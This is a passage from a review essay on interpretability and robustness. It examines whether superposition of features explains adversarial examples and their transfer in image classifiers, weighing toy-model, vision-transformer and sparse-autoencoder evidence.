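The number of classes can't explain the decline, even though having more classes could make the task harder without crowding. The network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions kept only 11.1%.

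The toy task also suggests why perturbations transfer. Rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations between the inputs determined how similar the arrangements were. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 33% when the inputs were correlated in pairs. When each class tended to be active together with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

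A perturbation can therefore transfer even if the inputs it changes aren't evidence for either label. Crawford and colleagues' test would classify such a perturbation as exploiting a useful feature, because it works on retrained copies of the network.

### The test in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores. They used only the overlaps between class directions to predict how each attack would change the scores of the eight classes other than the original and the target, and compared these predictions with the changes calculated from the pixel gradients. In one attack that changed the classification from truck to car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

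The attacks in this table had a budget of 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between two class directions:

| Dimensions | Overlap | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations show that the arrangement of the classes predicts an attack's side effects when the layer is narrow. This follows partly from algebra, because each class's score is w_c·h, so moving h from "truck" towards "car" must change the score of every class whose w_c overlaps with that direction.

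The last column is more informative about the cause of the vulnerability. Reducing the overlap by four-fifths left accuracy under attack almost unchanged. Accuracy under attack as a share of accuracy on ordinary images was slightly higher in the most crowded network, at 20% compared with 15%. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell as the layer narrowed, and conclude that the vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity. But the same figures are evidence against overlap between classes being the main cause in these networks. Overlap between features in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't vary, could still be responsible. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

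Stevinson and colleagues' explanation of why attacks transfer between networks may also depend on how the networks were trained. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes similarly from run to run, such as placing "cat" near "dog". When the researchers started from a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs. If class directions determine how well attacks transfer, attacks should transfer less well between the pretrained networks.

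### Intervening in both directions

Gorton and Lewis returned to networks that reconstruct their inputs, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. The average interference was about twice as high in one network with standard training as in one with adversarial training. Elhage and colleagues had also reduced superposition through adversarial training, but eliminating it took perturbations 80% as long as the input.

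Both papers estimate the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of the feature directions. The estimate is accurate only if each stored direction has a length of about 1. A network that kept all 100 features but shrank every direction to a length of 0.8 would appear to have lost 36 of them.

In August 2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* addressed this problem by counting a feature as dropped only if its direction vector was shorter than 0.01. By this measure, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard networks of the same size at each of four levels of sparsity.

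To find out which features the models drop, the paper's experiment scaled 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The paper calls those 70 non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust features every time, whereas standard training dropped none at the two highest levels of sparsity. The paper concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features, leaving fewer to store.

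This result is unsurprising given how the data were built. The attack could shift an input by a length of roughly 1, five times the largest value a faint feature could take. The data also had no labels to predict, so "non-robust" meant only "faint", whereas in a classifier, faint features can also be the best predictors of the label.

These experiments show that overlap can make a small network vulnerable and that adversarial training can reduce the overlap. Testing this in a full-size classifier would require changing the amount of superposition while holding everything else fixed, then measuring robustness. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to do this.

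### What a sparse autoencoder measures

They could still test whether adversarial training reduces superposition in a full-size classifier. They compared versions of ResNet18 that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. Since nobody has a list of the features in such a network, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions dᵢ, usually several times as many as the layer has dimensions, and approximates each set of activations x with only a few of them:

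x ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ, with most zᵢ equal to zero

The approximation was more accurate for the more robust networks with the same number of directions per input. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a network with more overlapping features should be harder to approximate. They say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

The activations of robust networks may simply vary in fewer directions. Suppose one layer's activations vary along eight perpendicular directions and another's along 400, all active at once. Neither layer has overlapping features, but an autoencoder limited to eight directions per input could reproduce the first exactly and the second only poorly. There is also some doubt about which layers were measured, because the paper gives widths of 256 to 2,048 for the ResNet18 stages, and the last stage of a ResNet18 has a width of 512.

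Even a sparse autoencoder that approximates activations accurately may use the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Three types accounted for 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth type, used in Gorton and Lewis's comparison, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also concludes that a method can reconstruct activations successfully without identifying the underlying directions.

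Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial images activated more dictionary entries than ordinary ones. In the last stage, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active entries from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method barely changed it. This is consistent with an attack that works through many features at once. But the autoencoder may use more entries for any activations unlike those in its training data.

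Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders differently and got a more mixed result. They calculated each dictionary entry's share pᵢ of the total activity and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

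In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced F by up to half in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. In smaller networks, it tended to raise F when the task was easy or the network was wide, and to lower it when the task was hard or the network was narrow. Bereska and colleagues conclude that robustness does not always require less superposition. Their findings could be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's result, since a network has less spare capacity when it must distinguish a thousand ImageNet classes than when it must distinguish ten CIFAR-10 classes.

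However, a larger F doesn't necessarily mean more overlap. If a layer with 512 neurons went from 60 effective features to 240, each feature could still have its own perpendicular direction. A sparse autoencoder's error and the number of features it finds both measure superposition only indirectly, so these conflicting studies don't settle whether superposition makes full-size classifiers vulnerable.

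### A rival account or a mechanism for the others

Interference adds up across features the way small changes add up across pixels in the linear account. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument doesn't explain why a network's scores are so sensitive to particular directions. Stevinson and colleagues propose that the arrangement of features determines which directions those are, so superposition could give the linear account a mechanism for this sensitivity.

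The overlap explanation fits less easily with the account based on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility largely as a property of patterns in the data. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust if its direction is perpendicular to those that decide the answer, and fragile if it overlaps with them. In one toy experiment, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the others, and attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged. Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained on supposedly robust images became vulnerable again, which also suggests that the network's own representation matters.

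Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition explains the relabelling experiments too, because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. But Kumano and colleagues proved that perturbations contain information about the classes under very general conditions, so those experiments don't favour superposition over other explanations.

### Order that looks like noise

If the superposition account is right, a perturbation can be highly ordered in activation space and still look like noise in the image. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this happens because the attack changes many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Suppose an attack raises 100 features equally, and each responds to its own pattern of pixels, such as an edge or a patch of fur. If the patterns are perpendicular and equally strong, each accounts for only 1% of the perturbation's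 squared length, so a person would be unlikely to recognise any of them.

A sparse perturbation wouldn't necessarily reveal the order. In the three-class example, the smallest single change that turns class 2 into class 1 is to the input for class 3, which is evidence for neither class. Similarly, StrAttack might change a patch of a goose photograph because a feature there overlaps with "sorrel" inside the network, even if that feature has nothing to do with geese or horses. The patch's location would correctly show where the network is sensitive, but it would be misleading about what the network uses to recognise either animal.

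Stevinson and colleagues tested ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, but neither they nor Gorton and Lewis examined sparse or grouped attacks. A researcher could easily check part of the idea by calculating the overlaps between classes from the weights of a network's last layer, then testing whether they predict which other class scores rise and fall when StrAttack changes the network's label for an image from "goose" to "sorrel".
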